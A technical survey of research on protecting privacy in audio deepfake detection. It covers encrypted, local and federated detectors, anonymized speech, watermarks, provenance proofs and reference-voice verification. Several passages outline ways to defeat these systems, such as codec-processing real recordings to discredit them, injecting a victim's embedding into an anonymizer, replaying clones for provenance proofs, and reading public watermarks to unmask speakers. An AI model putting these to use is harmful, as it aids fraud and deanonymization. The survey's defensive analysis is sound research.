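Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. As *PrivSpike* (2025) explains, the user encrypts the data, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and the user decrypts the result. The bank would keep the only key, so the detection company would learn neither the recording nor the score. The company also would not have to show the bank its model.

The difficulty is that the CKKS scheme, which is common in this work, essentially offers addition and multiplication. Most neural networks also use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *PRISM* (2025), which describes an image classifier for encrypted data, removes ReLU and max-pooling (picking the largest of several values) from the network for this reason. Designers can use a polynomial instead. For example,

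0.094 + 0.5*x* + 0.469*x*²

stays within 0.1 of ReLU for *x* between −1 and 1. But at *x* = −3 it gives about 2.8 where ReLU gives 0. The network therefore has to keep its numbers within a narrow range, and a designer cannot simply encrypt the input to an existing detector.

Computing on encrypted data is also slow. *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on distributed AI systems, gives a time of seconds to minutes for one encrypted run of ResNet-20, a very small image network, compared with microseconds without encryption. No published spoofing detector appears to run under homomorphic encryption, so there is no measured accuracy to compare. PRIVASP's network would be a natural first candidate because it has only one ReLU layer. Adapting a detector with XLS-R's 24 transformer layers would be much harder.

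### Running the detector locally

If the detector runs on the device that holds the recording, nobody has to send the recording anywhere. In *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) built a Chrome plug-in for journalists who must protect their sources. The researchers kept only the first seven of XLS-R's 24 transformer layers and put a logistic regression on top, which cut the model from about 300 million parameters to 101 million.

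Shortening the model made it more accurate as well as faster. The shortened model, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an average EER of 8.4% on six other datasets, compared with 16.9% for the full XLS-R model and 11.3% for a fine-tuned XLS-R with AASIST. Its EER ranged from 3.4% on WaveFake to 17.2% on TIMIT-TTS. The 8.4% average is probably a little optimistic, because Pascu and colleagues chose the seventh layer based on its results on these same datasets. The sixth layer averaged 10.4% and the eighth 11.6%.

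The plug-in checks the first five seconds of a file. The check took 3.4 seconds on one core of a fast desktop processor and 4.2 seconds on one core of a cheap laptop processor, with about 1 gigabyte of memory. So the plug-in can just keep up with live speech. The full XLS-R model took about nine seconds for the same clip.

A bank has far more computing power than a browser tab, so it could run a full-sized detector on its own servers without losing accuracy. But Chouchane and colleagues call local detection impractical because vendors do not want to hand over models that were expensive to develop. A fraudster who obtained a copy could also test cloned voices against it in private, as many times as they liked. Chouchane and colleagues mention trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor, as another way to run a network privately. A vendor might use one to place its detector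 inside the bank without letting the bank copy it, though the bank would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

SafeEar splits the work between the phone and the company. The phone only has to run the codec, and the company can update the classifier whenever new generators appear. SafeEar's total computing time was 3.7% of the length of the audio, about two to three times that of AASIST or the Wav2Vec2 detector on the same hardware. Li and colleagues consider the codec light enough for a phone but don't report how long it takes to run on one.

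### Training on recordings that stay where they are

A vendor whose detector runs inside banks no longer receives examples of the latest fakes. Federated training tries to solve this problem. Each bank trains a copy of the detector on its own recordings and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them and sends back a new version. This protects the people in the training recordings, but not a caller whose bank sends the call to an outside company for checking.

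Yu, Guo and colleagues simulated two clients, one with the ASVspoof 2019 data and the other with Codecfake, a large set of codec-based fakes. In each round, a penalty discouraged the clients' parameters from moving too far from the shared version. Their detector combined Wav2Vec2 and AASIST. The table gives its average EER over ASVspoof 2019 and seven Codecfake test conditions.

| Training | Average EER |
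|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 only | 36.40% |
| Codecfake only | 0.63% |
| Both datasets in one place | 0.19% |
| Federated, data kept apart | 0.27% |

Keeping the data apart worsened the detector's results by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though most test conditions used familiar codecs. On the In-the-Wild dataset, the federated detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.98%.

Yu and colleagues credit a new way of combining the clients' parameters. For each layer, the server calculates the average *c* of the clients' parameters and gives client *k*, whose parameters are *w*ₖ, a weight proportional to

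1 / (‖*w*ₖ − *c*‖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant. Clients far from the average therefore count for less. But with only two clients, the average lies exactly halfway between them, so both always get a weight of one half. In this experiment, the new method is the same as taking a plain average.

The improvement over a standard method, which had an average EER of 0.68%, therefore probably came from giving both clients equal weight. Federated systems usually weight clients by how much data they have, which would give the ASVspoof client only about 3% of the influence. The method has not been tested with dozens of banks, some of them with unusual data.

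In *FedCFM* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, each client also trains a small generative model that produces artificial XLS-R embeddings of the kinds of fakes it has encountered. It sends this model to the other clients, which can then train on imitations of fakes they have never received. With five training datasets, the resulting detector had a lower EER on all 12 test sets than a conventional detector trained on the same data in one place. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 3.01%, compared with 5.72% for the conventional detector. The two detectors use different training methods, so this does not mean that keeping data apart improves accuracy.

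Neither federated study reports an attack on the information that clients exchange, though Li and colleagues warn that confidential recordings can leak from a trained model. The generative models in *FedCFM* are a particular concern because they are designed to produce embeddings that resemble a client's. They cover only fake recordings, but a bank's fakes are mostly clones of its customers' voices.

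Yu and colleagues argue that turning such embeddings back into audio usually requires a specially built model. But an attacker could build one, and could also recognize a voice without audio by using a speaker-verification network trained on XLS-R embeddings to test whether the artificial embeddings resemble a particular customer's.

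## Are people who disguise their own voice mistaken for fakes?

Someone who publishes speech in a disguised voice really said the words and is not impersonating anyone, but a machine produced the sound. A detector that can label recordings only as "bona fide" or "spoofed" has no correct label for this speech.

Anonymizers differ in how much of the original speech they keep. The main reference system in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) keeps the speaker's pitch and a numerical description of the speech sounds, while an anonymizer that works from a transcript keeps only the words.

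Researchers disagree even about how to label a recording that software has rebuilt without changing the voice. CVoiceFake, the dataset that Li and colleagues built to test SafeEar, labels real speech as fake once it has passed through a vocoder. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing detectors on 31 datasets, classes the same clips as "vocoded real" because a vocoder alone changes neither the words nor the manner of speaking. Flagging such a clip as fake therefore counts as an error only under *AUDDT*'s labels. Neither standard settles how to label a real person speaking in an invented voice.

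### Five anonymizers against 36 detectors

In *A Tandem Framework Balancing Privacy and Security for Voice User Interfaces*, Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle carried out what they believe was the first systematic study of spoofing and anonymization together. They tested the VoicePrivacy 2020 reference system and four voice-conversion systems. One voice-conversion system generated speech with WORLD, a vocoder based on signal processing, and the other three used Parallel WaveGAN, a neural vocoder.

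They trained 36 detectors on ASVspoof 2019, one for each combination of three kinds of input, three versions of a small neural network and four loss functions. The inputs were full spectrograms, filter-bank energies (the energy in 60 evenly spaced frequency bands) and cepstral coefficients, which compress similar energies further. The table gives the lowest and highest EER (%) among the 12 detectors with each input.

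| Input | ASVspoof 2019 attacks | VoicePrivacy 2020 system | WORLD system | Parallel WaveGAN systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-bank energies | 3.34–7.04 | 0.41–3.64 | 0.13–0.35 | 0.13–0.36 |
| Cepstral coefficients | 1.92–3.18 | 6.01–27.06 | 5.24–18.74 | 5.37–18.76 |
| Spectrogram | 2.37–4.84 | 1.00–53.00 | 0.42–32.44 | 0.42–37.49 |

A low EER is bad for the disguised speaker here, because it means the detector can separate disguised speech from real speech almost perfectly. All 12 detectors that used filter-bank energies did this for speech disguised with the four voice-conversion systems, and they recognised it more easily than the attacks in ASVspoof. Cepstral coefficients worked best on the ASVspoof attacks but less well on disguised speech.

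The 53% came from a spectrogram detector tested on the VoicePrivacy system. It did slightly worse than guessing, so it would have been little more likely to flag disguised speakers as fake than anyone else. The input alone doesn't explain this result, because a second detector with the same input and network but a different loss function had an EER of 1.15%. On the ASVspoof attacks, the first detector had an EER of 4.84% and the second 2.94%, so a standard benchmark would have shown little of the difference between them.

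Eleven of the EERs for the voice-conversion systems are exactly 6.25%, or one in 16, and two more are 12.5%. This repetition suggests that the test used few disguised recordings, so small differences between the results mean little.

Aloufi and colleagues think the detectors succeeded because every anonymizer in the test needs a vocoder to make its waveform.

### Would current detectors do the same?

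Since then, only one paper seems to have tested a self-supervised detector on disguised speech, and that test was a side result. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) transcribed phone conversations, paraphrased them with a language model, and used the text-to-speech system XTTS to read out the result in an invented voice. SSL-AASIST, which feeds features from a self-supervised model into AASIST, distinguished the disguised speech from the original very accurately, even with only a few utterances from each speaker.

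The disguised speech was also much cleaner than the original phone recordings. Software that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's naturalness gave the disguised speech 3.14 out of 5 and the originals 2.09. The detector may therefore have responded partly to the quality of the phone line.

Nobody appears to have published a test of current detectors on the leading VoicePrivacy entries. Researchers running one should send the disguised and original recordings through the same phone codec, set the detector's threshold beforehand, and report how many disguised speakers the detector flags as fake.

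Evidence from neural codecs suggests that detectors would flag many people who disguise their voices. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, passed the real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 through several neural codecs and left the fakes unchanged. Recent self-supervised detectors then did much worse with every codec except DAC, whose output ARCAS also often accepted as real. These recordings kept their speakers' voices. An anonymizer changes the voice as well, so its output should be at least as likely to be flagged.

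Someone could also use this weakness to discredit a genuine recording. A politician's aide could run an embarrassing recording through a neural codec, circulate the copy, and cite the detector's result as evidence that the recording is fake. Cuccovillo and colleagues call this a low-cost false-positive attack.

### Four labels in place of two

*What Counts as Real?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to judge separately whether speech came from a person or a generator and whether other software had processed it afterwards. This gives four labels instead of two.

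They matched each of 2,575 real audiobook recordings with a synthetic version of the same sentence in the same voice. The synthetic versions came from ten text-to-speech systems. They then processed both kinds of speech in two ways. Voice-quality conversion made a voice breathy, creaky, creaky only at the end of the sentence, or "modal" (ordinary). Restoration, with a system called Sidon, rebuilt the recording as clean speech.

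The detector was DF-Arena 1B, which uses a billion-parameter XLS-R model. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues kept XLS-R fixed and retrained only the last part of the detector. After training on the audiobook pairs and their converted versions, the detector was about 99% accurate on similar material. On ASVspoof 5, it still told processed from unprocessed speech with an EER of 0.2%, but its EER for telling human from synthetic speech was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

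Adding speech from ASVspoof 5 to the training data, with and without voice-quality conversion, lowered that EER to 13.1%. The table shows how one such detector labelled 8,000 other clips from ASVspoof 5.

| Actual speech | Labelled human | Labelled human, processed | Labelled synthetic | Labelled synthetic, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,894 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Human, processed | 0 | 1,317 | 0 | 683 |
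| Synthetic | 38 | 0 | 1,960 | 2 |
| Synthetic, processed | 0 | 229 | 0 | 1,771 |

The detector made only two errors in identifying which clips had been processed. But it labeled 683 of the 2,000 processed human recordings (34%) as synthetic, compared with 5% of the unprocessed ones. Processing also raised the share of synthetic clips labeled as human from 2% to 11%.

The detector had trained on the same kind of conversion, so unfamiliar processing cannot explain these errors. The conversion also left some signs of the source. On the audiobook pairs, making the end of a sentence creaky increased the average difference between real and synthetic speech by 0.61 decibels on a measure related to how long the vocal folds stay open.

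Human and synthetic clips were equally common in this test. If nine in ten of the processed recordings sent to a newsroom came from real people, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 78% of the processed recordings it labeled synthetic would be human.

Having four labels did not make the detector better at identifying the source. A version trained on the same data with two labels had an EER of 12.9%. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues value the extra labels mainly because they show where the errors occur. A newsroom could use them the same way, treating "processed" as a reliable finding and "synthetic, processed" as a weak one.

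A detector trained on one kind of processed speech can still fail on another. A two-label version trained on voice-quality conversion, but not on restoration, correctly identified only 11.8% of restored human speech. Adding restored speech to its training data raised this to 88%. If anonymizers differ from one another as much as these two kinds of processing do, a detector would need training examples from each new one.

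Processing is also harder to detect when less of the recording has been changed. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues converted only a tenth of the speech in each clip, the EER for detecting the processing was about 47%. It was still 28% when they converted half.

### Can a detector recognise a human source behind a disguise?

Voice-quality conversion and restoration both aim to keep the speaker's identity, so these results are only indirect evidence about anonymization. The 34% error rate does not estimate how often a detector would reject anonymized speakers. Detectors could well reject them more often, because an anonymizer also removes features of the original voice that might show that a person was speaking.

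For some anonymizers, identifying the source from the sound is impossible. Suppose an anonymizer transcribes a recording, discards the audio and passes the text to a speech generator with a randomly chosen voice. If a person and a cloning system say the same sentence, and the transcripts are identical, the anonymizer produces the same range of outputs for both:

P(output | words, human source) = P(output | words, synthetic source).

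No detector, however much it is trained, can use the output to distinguish a person's disguised voice from a fake. At most, it could find clues in the words, such as hesitations that a generator would be unlikely to produce.

Anonymizers that keep the original timing and pitch give a detector more evidence, since a generator's rhythm may differ from a person's. But rhythm and melody also help an attacker identify the speaker, as the multilingual VoicePrivacy results showed, so keeping them for detection can weaken anonymity.

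### What each kind of error costs

Disguised speakers can find a false alarm unusually hard to correct. A bank customer whose call is flagged can answer security questions or visit a branch, but a whistleblower whose recording a platform labels as fake may be able to prove it is genuine only by giving up the anonymity that made it safe to speak. If platforms removed everything that detectors flagged, they would do the most harm to people with good reasons to hide their identity.

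A bank has less reason to accept a disguised voice, because its customers want to be identified and a well-disguised voice would fail speaker verification anyway. The conflict therefore matters most when people publish speech or send it to someone who doesn't need to know their name.

Developers could train detectors to accept more processed speech. Cuccovillo and colleagues recommend passing real training recordings through the same vocoders as the synthetic ones, while keeping the label "natural", so that the vocoder's traces don't predict the label. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to codecs. Its method passes both real and fake speech through codecs, keeps the original labels, and trains the detector to represent each clip and its codec version alike.

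The same could be done with anonymizers, but that could also let impersonators through. Running a cloned voice through an unmodified anonymizer doesn't help a fraudster, because the result no longer sounds like the victim. The risk is that a fraudster could modify the anonymizer to insert the victim's speaker embedding, and a detector trained to ignore the software's traces may ignore them in the resulting clone too.

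A service could reduce this risk by comparing processed speech with the voices of people whom fraudsters are likely to imitate, and accepting it only if it matches none of them. This would not stop someone from inventing a witness with a text-to-speech system, because a made-up voice impersonates nobody but can still pass for that of a real person who wished to remain anonymous.

Aloufi and colleagues suggest that a service and its users agree on one anonymizer, so that the service can accept its output and block other machine-made speech. This is safe only if the service knows that the anonymizer ran unmodified on a real recording. The service cannot establish that from acoustic traces, so the anonymizer or the recording device would have to attach other evidence.

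### Watermarks on disguised speech

An anonymizer could mark its own output with a watermark, a faint signal that software can read but listeners barely notice. *Improving Security in McAdams Coefficient-Based Speaker Anonymization by Watermarking Method* (Mawalim and Unoki, 2021) describes an anonymizer that builds the watermark into the disguise. In each frame, it shifts the voice's resonances by one of two amounts, which stand for 0 and 1. However, simple resonance shifting barely hides the speaker's identity from recent attackers.

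*Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (Zheng, Hua and Miao, 2026) presents a watermark that works with any anonymizer and lets a trusted authority identify the speaker later, for instance to investigate misuse. The software computes a speaker embedding of 192 numbers from the original recording and reduces each number to one bit, 0 if it is negative and 1 otherwise. It then splits the disguised recording into 12 equal parts and hides 16 of the bits in each, using AudioSeal, a public watermarking system.

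The authority reads the bits, turns each 0 into −1, and compares the result with a list of signs computed from known recordings of a person. If the two lists differ in *h* places, their cosine similarity is

cos = 1 − 2*h*/192.

A few misread bits therefore do little harm. After Zheng and colleagues smoothed the audio from one anonymizer, about 2.6 of the 192 bits in each recording (1.36%) were wrong. Only 14% of recordings still had every bit right, but 2.6 errors change the cosine by at most 0.03. The EER for identifying the speaker was about 0.96% with or without smoothing.

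Speeding up the recording by a quarter made half of the watermark's bits wrong, and identification was no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues tested 13 kinds of distortion but not trimming, which could be a bigger problem in practice. If a newsroom broadcasts ten seconds of an interview, the software divides those ten seconds into 12 new parts, which no longer match the original ones. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) reports that the neural codecs DAC and WavTokenizer also badly disrupted AudioSeal's watermarks.

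The watermark barely changed how well the disguise worked against an attacker who analysed only the voice. With T24, a strong entry in the 2026 VoicePrivacy challenge, that attacker's EER was about 40% with or without the watermark. But AudioSeal's decoder is public, so anyone with a recording of a suspected speaker could read the bits and make the same comparison as the authority. The EER would then fall to about 1%, and the disguise would give almost no protection.

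Encrypting the bits would prevent this, as long as the key changed with each recording. With a fixed key, outsiders might still notice that two recordings carried similar bits and conclude that the speaker was the same.

A watermark that only labels a recording as an honest disguise would not need to contain the speaker's identity. It would have to be hard to forge, but AudioSeal's generator and decoder are both public, so a fraudster could put the same mark on a clone. To prevent this, the anonymizer would need to add a digital signature made with a secret key, and someone would have to keep fraudsters from extracting the key from the software.

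### Proving that a microphone recorded it

A recording device could instead supply cryptographic proof of where the recording came from. Ordinary provenance systems may expose the person who made the recording, since a signature from a particular phone can be traced to its owner. *Trust the Voice, Hide the Source* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving only that the recording came from some device in an authorised group.

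Their system also proves that the published version differs from the original only by the declared edits, without revealing what the editor removed. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true but discloses nothing else. A journalist could cut out a name and still show that the rest was unchanged.

Fu and colleagues tested their system by removing 16,384 audio samples from a recording of 524,288, or about one second out of 33 at 16,000 samples per second. The system produced the proof 398 times as fast as a general-purpose method and checked it 160 times as fast. They report that the part that runs on the recording device is practical even for devices with little computing power.

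The system hides the device, but the published recording still contains the speaker's voice. Protecting the speaker too would require the declared edit to be the anonymization. Fu and colleagues say their approach supports many audio transformations, and proving that resonances were shifted by a fixed rule might be manageable. Proving that a neural anonymizer with millions of parameters ran correctly would be much harder than proving a cut.

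A valid proof would show that a disguised recording began with sound reaching a microphone, which a detector cannot do. It would not show that a person made the sound, so a fraudster could play a clone through a loudspeaker in front of an authorised phone and receive a valid proof. The service would still need to run a detector for replayed speech before the anonymizer removed the evidence, and even the strong commercial detector ARCAS handled replayed speech poorly.

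### Hiding from machines but not from listeners

Some people want listeners to recognise them but don't want software to identify them or clone their voices. A politician or video maker, for example, cannot replace their voice with a stranger's. Researchers have therefore developed perturbations, small changes to a recording that cause errors in speaker-recognition networks without changing how the voice sounds to people.

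Some of these methods still generate a new waveform. *Asynchronous Voice Anonymization Using Adversarial Perturbation On Speaker Embedding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) slightly altered the speaker embedding and rebuilt the speech with YourTTS. In 61% of cases, all three listeners thought this version and one rebuilt without the alteration sounded like the same speaker. The altered speech is as synthetic as any other YourTTS output, so a detector could flag it, although YourTTS was the hardest generator to detect in the open condition of ASVspoof 5.

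*Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter the original recording without a vocoder. A network adds a small perturbation to the strength of each frequency, and ordinary signal processing turns the result back into sound. During training, the network learns to move the embeddings of different speakers away from their originals and towards a common average. Listeners rated the altered voices about as similar to the originals (4.28 out of 5) as two copies of the original were to each other (4.30).

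The protection depends heavily on which speaker-recognition network an attacker uses. Against the network that guided the training, the EER rose from 1.5% to 46.8%. Against ResNet100, a stronger network that was not used in the training, the EER rose only from 0.6% to 7.0%. Storing the audio with less precision also removed most of the protection, lowering the EER from 46.8% to 7.6%.

Other perturbations aim to spoil any clone made from a published recording. With *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), for example, a speaker alters each recording before publishing it, so that speaker verification rejects clones made from it. *Enkidu* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes one reusable pattern from a few samples of a person's speech and can add it to new speech in real time. Its tests covered five speaker-verification models and six text-to-speech models.

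No published experiment appears to have measured how these perturbations affect spoofing detectors. Adding a perturbation without a vocoder avoids the most obvious traces of an anonymizer. But the perturbation is itself an artificial pattern, and a detector might treat it as a sign of synthesis. It might also make cloned speech look more genuine, as the Malafide filter did in ASVspoof 5. Running a detector on the same real and cloned recordings before and after the perturbation would show whether either effect occurs, and Chen, Guo and colleagues have published the code for their perturbation.

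## Does a stored sample of the real voice improve detection, and what does it expose?

The detectors described so far analyze a recording on its own, and some are designed to ignore who is speaking. A bank that keeps genuine recordings of its customers could instead use speaker verification to detect fakes. In the SInMT experiments, reinforcing identity in training helped almost as much as removing it, which hints that identity might be useful evidence.

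### Detection by comparison

Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*, tested this idea with networks that had learned to recognise speakers from real speech only. The network computes an embedding *x* of the suspect recording and embeddings *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ of genuine recordings of the claimed speaker. One version compares *x* with the average of the genuine embeddings. The other uses the best single match,

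*s* = maxᵢ sim(*x*, *r*ᵢ),

and labels the recording fake if *s* falls below a threshold. The best-match rule suits people whose recordings vary a lot, because a real clip only has to resemble one of the references. On In-the-Wild, it lowered the EER of the strongest network from 25% to 15%.

That network, the audio half of a system for detecting fake videos, had EERs of 10% on ASVspoof 2019 and 21% on FakeAVCeleb, a set of cloned celebrity voices. RawGAT-ST, a conventional detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 1% on that dataset but did worse than guessing on FakeAVCeleb (66%) and In-the-Wild (53%). The FakeAVCeleb comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the clips come from VoxCeleb2, the same collection used to train the speaker networks, and their training data may include the same people.

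The group's follow-up, *Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2024), replaced the speaker networks with general-purpose audio models and used no training. The table gives EERs in per cent. The 2021 column covers only recordings whose speaker is known.

| Method | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
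| AASIST, trained on fakes, no reference | 0.83 | 11.20 | 43.01 |
| Comparison with ECAPA-TDNN | 20.04 | 4.74 | 27.37 |
| Comparison with WavLM, speaker-recognition version | 15.12 | 0.00 | 23.52 |
| Comparison with a 2-billion-parameter XLS-R | 8.65 | 5.15 | 19.19 |
| Comparison with BEATs | 2.73 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

BEATs is a general audio model with only 90 million parameters. Its 1.62% error rate on In-the-Wild is slightly better than the best results there from the research detectors described earlier, which were trained on many fakes. Speakers had between 3 and 711 reference clips each, with an average of 240. With only five, a real clip scored higher than a fake more than 90% of the time.

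Pianese and colleagues attribute the success of BEATs to the high-level features it learns, but the choice of reference clips may explain much of it. In the In-the-Wild tests, they compared each real clip with other real clips of the same person. Those clips last less than four seconds on average, so many probably come from the same interview or speech. Clips from the same recording would share a microphone, a room and background noise, which a general sound model is likely to pick up. A clone would lack that match even if it reproduced the voice perfectly.

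The WavLM speaker network's perfect score on ASVspoof 2021 also looks suspicious, because the same network had an EER of 15.12% on the cleaner 2019 data. The perfect score may have arisen because the reference sets contained differently compressed copies of the test recordings. A fairer test would use references and real test clips recorded on different occasions with different microphones. A bank would face those conditions when a customer enrolled in a branch and later phoned from a car.

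### Why better clones weaken the method

Because the method uses no fakes in training, it is not tuned to any particular generator. A conventional detector depends on a new generator leaving traces like those of older ones, while a comparison requires only that the clone differ measurably from the target's voice.

Developers of voice-cloning systems try to eliminate that difference. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with one track for building voice generators and another for resisting them. One measure in the generator track is the clone's similarity to the target speaker. If clones' embeddings had the same distribution as the real person's, comparing embeddings would do no better than guessing.

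The evidence for the method comes mostly from fakes made by older or unidentified generators. The FakeAVCeleb clones were made with SV2TTS, an early system for copying a voice from a short sample, and the ASVspoof 2019 fakes are even older. Ordinary speaker verification was already no better than guessing against the most effective fakes of 2021, so a bank would also need a conventional detector.

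### Accepting one person and rejecting everyone else

Spoofing-robust speaker verification combines the two checks. It has to accept the true speaker and reject two kinds of intruder: other people using their own voices, and fakes of the true speaker. Researchers usually measure performance with the a-DCF, a cost based on three error rates:

- ***M*:** the share of true speakers whom the system rejects.
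- ***O*:** the share of other people whom it accepts.
- ***K*:** the share of fakes that it accepts.

Wu and colleagues assume that 94.05% of attempts come from the true speaker, 0.95% from other people and 5% from fakes. They count accepting either kind of intruder as ten times as bad as rejecting the true speaker. This gives a cost of 0.9405*M* + 0.095*O* + 0.5*K*. Accepting everyone would cost 0.595, and dividing by that amount gives

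a-DCF = 1.58*M* + 0.16*O* + 0.84*K*.

A perfect system scores 0, and one that accepts everyone scores 1. Because the weight on *O* is small, a system can accept a fifth of ordinary impostors and add only 0.03 to its score. This may be too lenient for a bank worried about impersonation by customers' relatives or former partners.

Most of the recent systems train or test on SpoofCeleb, the official training data for WildSpoof's verification track. It contains real speech by 1,251 celebrities, with the noise and echo of the original videos, and about 2.4 million clips from 23 text-to-speech systems.

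### Cascaded, shared and jointly trained systems

A cascade runs a detector first and then a speaker-verification system. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade entered in the WildSpoof challenge, with an XLS-R detector followed by the combined scores of three speaker networks. Its a-DCF was 0.046 on SpoofCeleb, 0.192 on WildSpoof-TTS and 0.409 on ASVspoof 5, which are three of the challenge's four test sets.

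A cascade needs two large networks. In their later shared-encoder paper, whose detector results are discussed above, Farhadipour and colleagues use one pretrained model for both tasks and keep it fixed. Each task has its own small set of learned inputs, called prompts, that steer the model towards either the voice or the artifacts. The system multiplies the two scores, so a recording has to score well on both.

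Their system had an a-DCF of 0.038 on SpoofCeleb, compared with 0.047 for a cascade with two separate networks. A third system, which put voice and artifacts into a single embedding, had an a-DCF of 0.230, and its detector did no better than guessing. But the third system also used a much smaller network without the same large-scale pretraining, so its result doesn't show that a single embedding is a bad idea.

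Farhadipour and colleagues trained the shared-encoder system on ASVspoof 5, and it had an a-DCF of 0.092 on the evaluation set. The winner of the challenge's open condition, an ensemble of 12 systems, had an a-DCF of 0.076. But the shared-encoder system's training included all seven codecs used in the evaluation, and a bank could not count on training its system on every codec it would encounter.

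*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training the two parts together. It used embeddings from a speaker network, ReDimNet, and a detector, SSL-AASIST. One system combined the scores of the two networks after separate training. The other used a common goal to train the stages that turn the embeddings into a decision. The a-DCF values use different weights from those above, so they can be compared only with each other.

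| ASVspoof 5 evaluation set | a-DCF | EER, true speaker against other people | EER, true speaker against fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 0.251 | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Joint training | 0.196 | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Joint training made the system better at rejecting fakes but nearly doubled its error rate on other people. Kurnaz and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight they gave to fakes. But when they set that weight to zero, the error rate on other people was still 7.9%, which suggests another cause. Training also used a second loss that treated fakes and other people alike, which may have continued to favour detecting fakes.

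Joint training did not help with the hardest clones. For fakes from YourTTS, the EER was 23.5% with separate training and 24.2% with joint training. For fakes from XTTS, another cloning system, joint training lowered the EER from 4.6% to 1.1%.

### Three classes instead of two

A system can also learn to distinguish the true speaker, other people and fakes as three classes. Liu, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier this way in *Generalizing Speaker Verification for Spoof Awareness in the Embedding Space*. The classifier uses only speaker embeddings, so no separate detector has to run during a call. It lowered the EER on fakes by up to half compared with older ways of scoring the embeddings.

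Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, process the reference and the new recording together. To reach a decision, their system computes how probable the pair of recordings would be under each explanation and takes

log [ *P*(true) / (*w* · *P*(other) + (1 − *w*) · *P*(fake)) ],

where *w* is the expected share of other people among all intruders. With the WildSpoof assumptions, *w* = 0.0095/0.0595, or about 0.16. A bank could change *w* without retraining. It could also see which kind of intruder the system suspected, and ask a caller with the wrong voice different questions from one with a suspiciously artificial voice.

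With the same underlying network, the three-class system had an a-DCF (lower is better) of 0.130 on SpoofCeleb, compared with 0.238 and 0.264 for two systems that produce a single score. On ASVspoof 5, its a-DCF was 0.603, slightly worse than one single-score system's 0.588 and equal, after rounding, to the other's. Replacing the network with a large pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model lowered the three-class result to 0.451. The pretrained model therefore changed the ASVspoof 5 result more than using three classes instead of a single score did.

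### Losses on other data

The cascade's poor result on ASVspoof 5 shows that a reference voice doesn't by itself make a combined system reliable on new data. The detector is the most likely weak point. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on SpoofCeleb and also tested them on the ASVspoof 5 development set. The table gives the detectors' EERs in per cent, measured without a reference voice.

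| Detector trained on SpoofCeleb | SpoofCeleb | ASVspoof 5 development set |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base+ | 0.06 | 11.89 |
| WavLM Base+, trained with signal distortions | 0.04 | 6.97 |
| Dasheng, 86 million parameters | 0.12 | 5.16 |
| Dasheng, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.09 | 1.63 |
| The same, trained with varied features | 0.15 | 1.19 |

Dasheng, like BEATs, is a general audio model. Its smallest version is about the size of WavLM Base+ but handled the change of dataset better. The detector in the last row was trained with random changes to the average and spread of the features, to imitate unfamiliar recording conditions. These changes made it slightly worse on SpoofCeleb and better on ASVspoof 5, so a developer who tested only on SpoofCeleb would have rejected them. The development set contains none of the codecs or adversarial filters in the evaluation set, so 1.19% is probably too optimistic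 for harder recordings.

These studies don't establish how much the reference itself helps detect fakes. To measure that, researchers would need to test one modern detector on the same recent clones, with and without a reference recorded on a different occasion, while holding constant how often it rejects the real speaker.

### What the stored voice exposes

To use any of these methods, the bank has to keep a sample or embedding of the customer's voice. Keeping only a short sample does not remove the risk of cloning. Tan and colleagues got their best development results with a single two-second reference, but that is not much less than the three seconds VALL-E needs to clone a voice. An embedding is safer than audio, but it can still help steer a voice generator, and anyone who has it can search recordings of unknown people for the customer. Because embeddings from one network don't work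 with another, the bank also has a reason to keep the original audio in case it changes systems.

Customers can't easily change their voice as they would a leaked password, so an impersonator could keep using a leaked sample against every other organisation that recognises them by voice. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even without a leak, a verification system's similarity scores can reveal enough about an enrolled voice to help an impersonator.

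### How the law treats voiceprints

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm unique identification. A speaker embedding fits this definition well. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Customers who withdraw their consent can demand erasure under Article 17 if the bank has no other legal ground for keeping the data.

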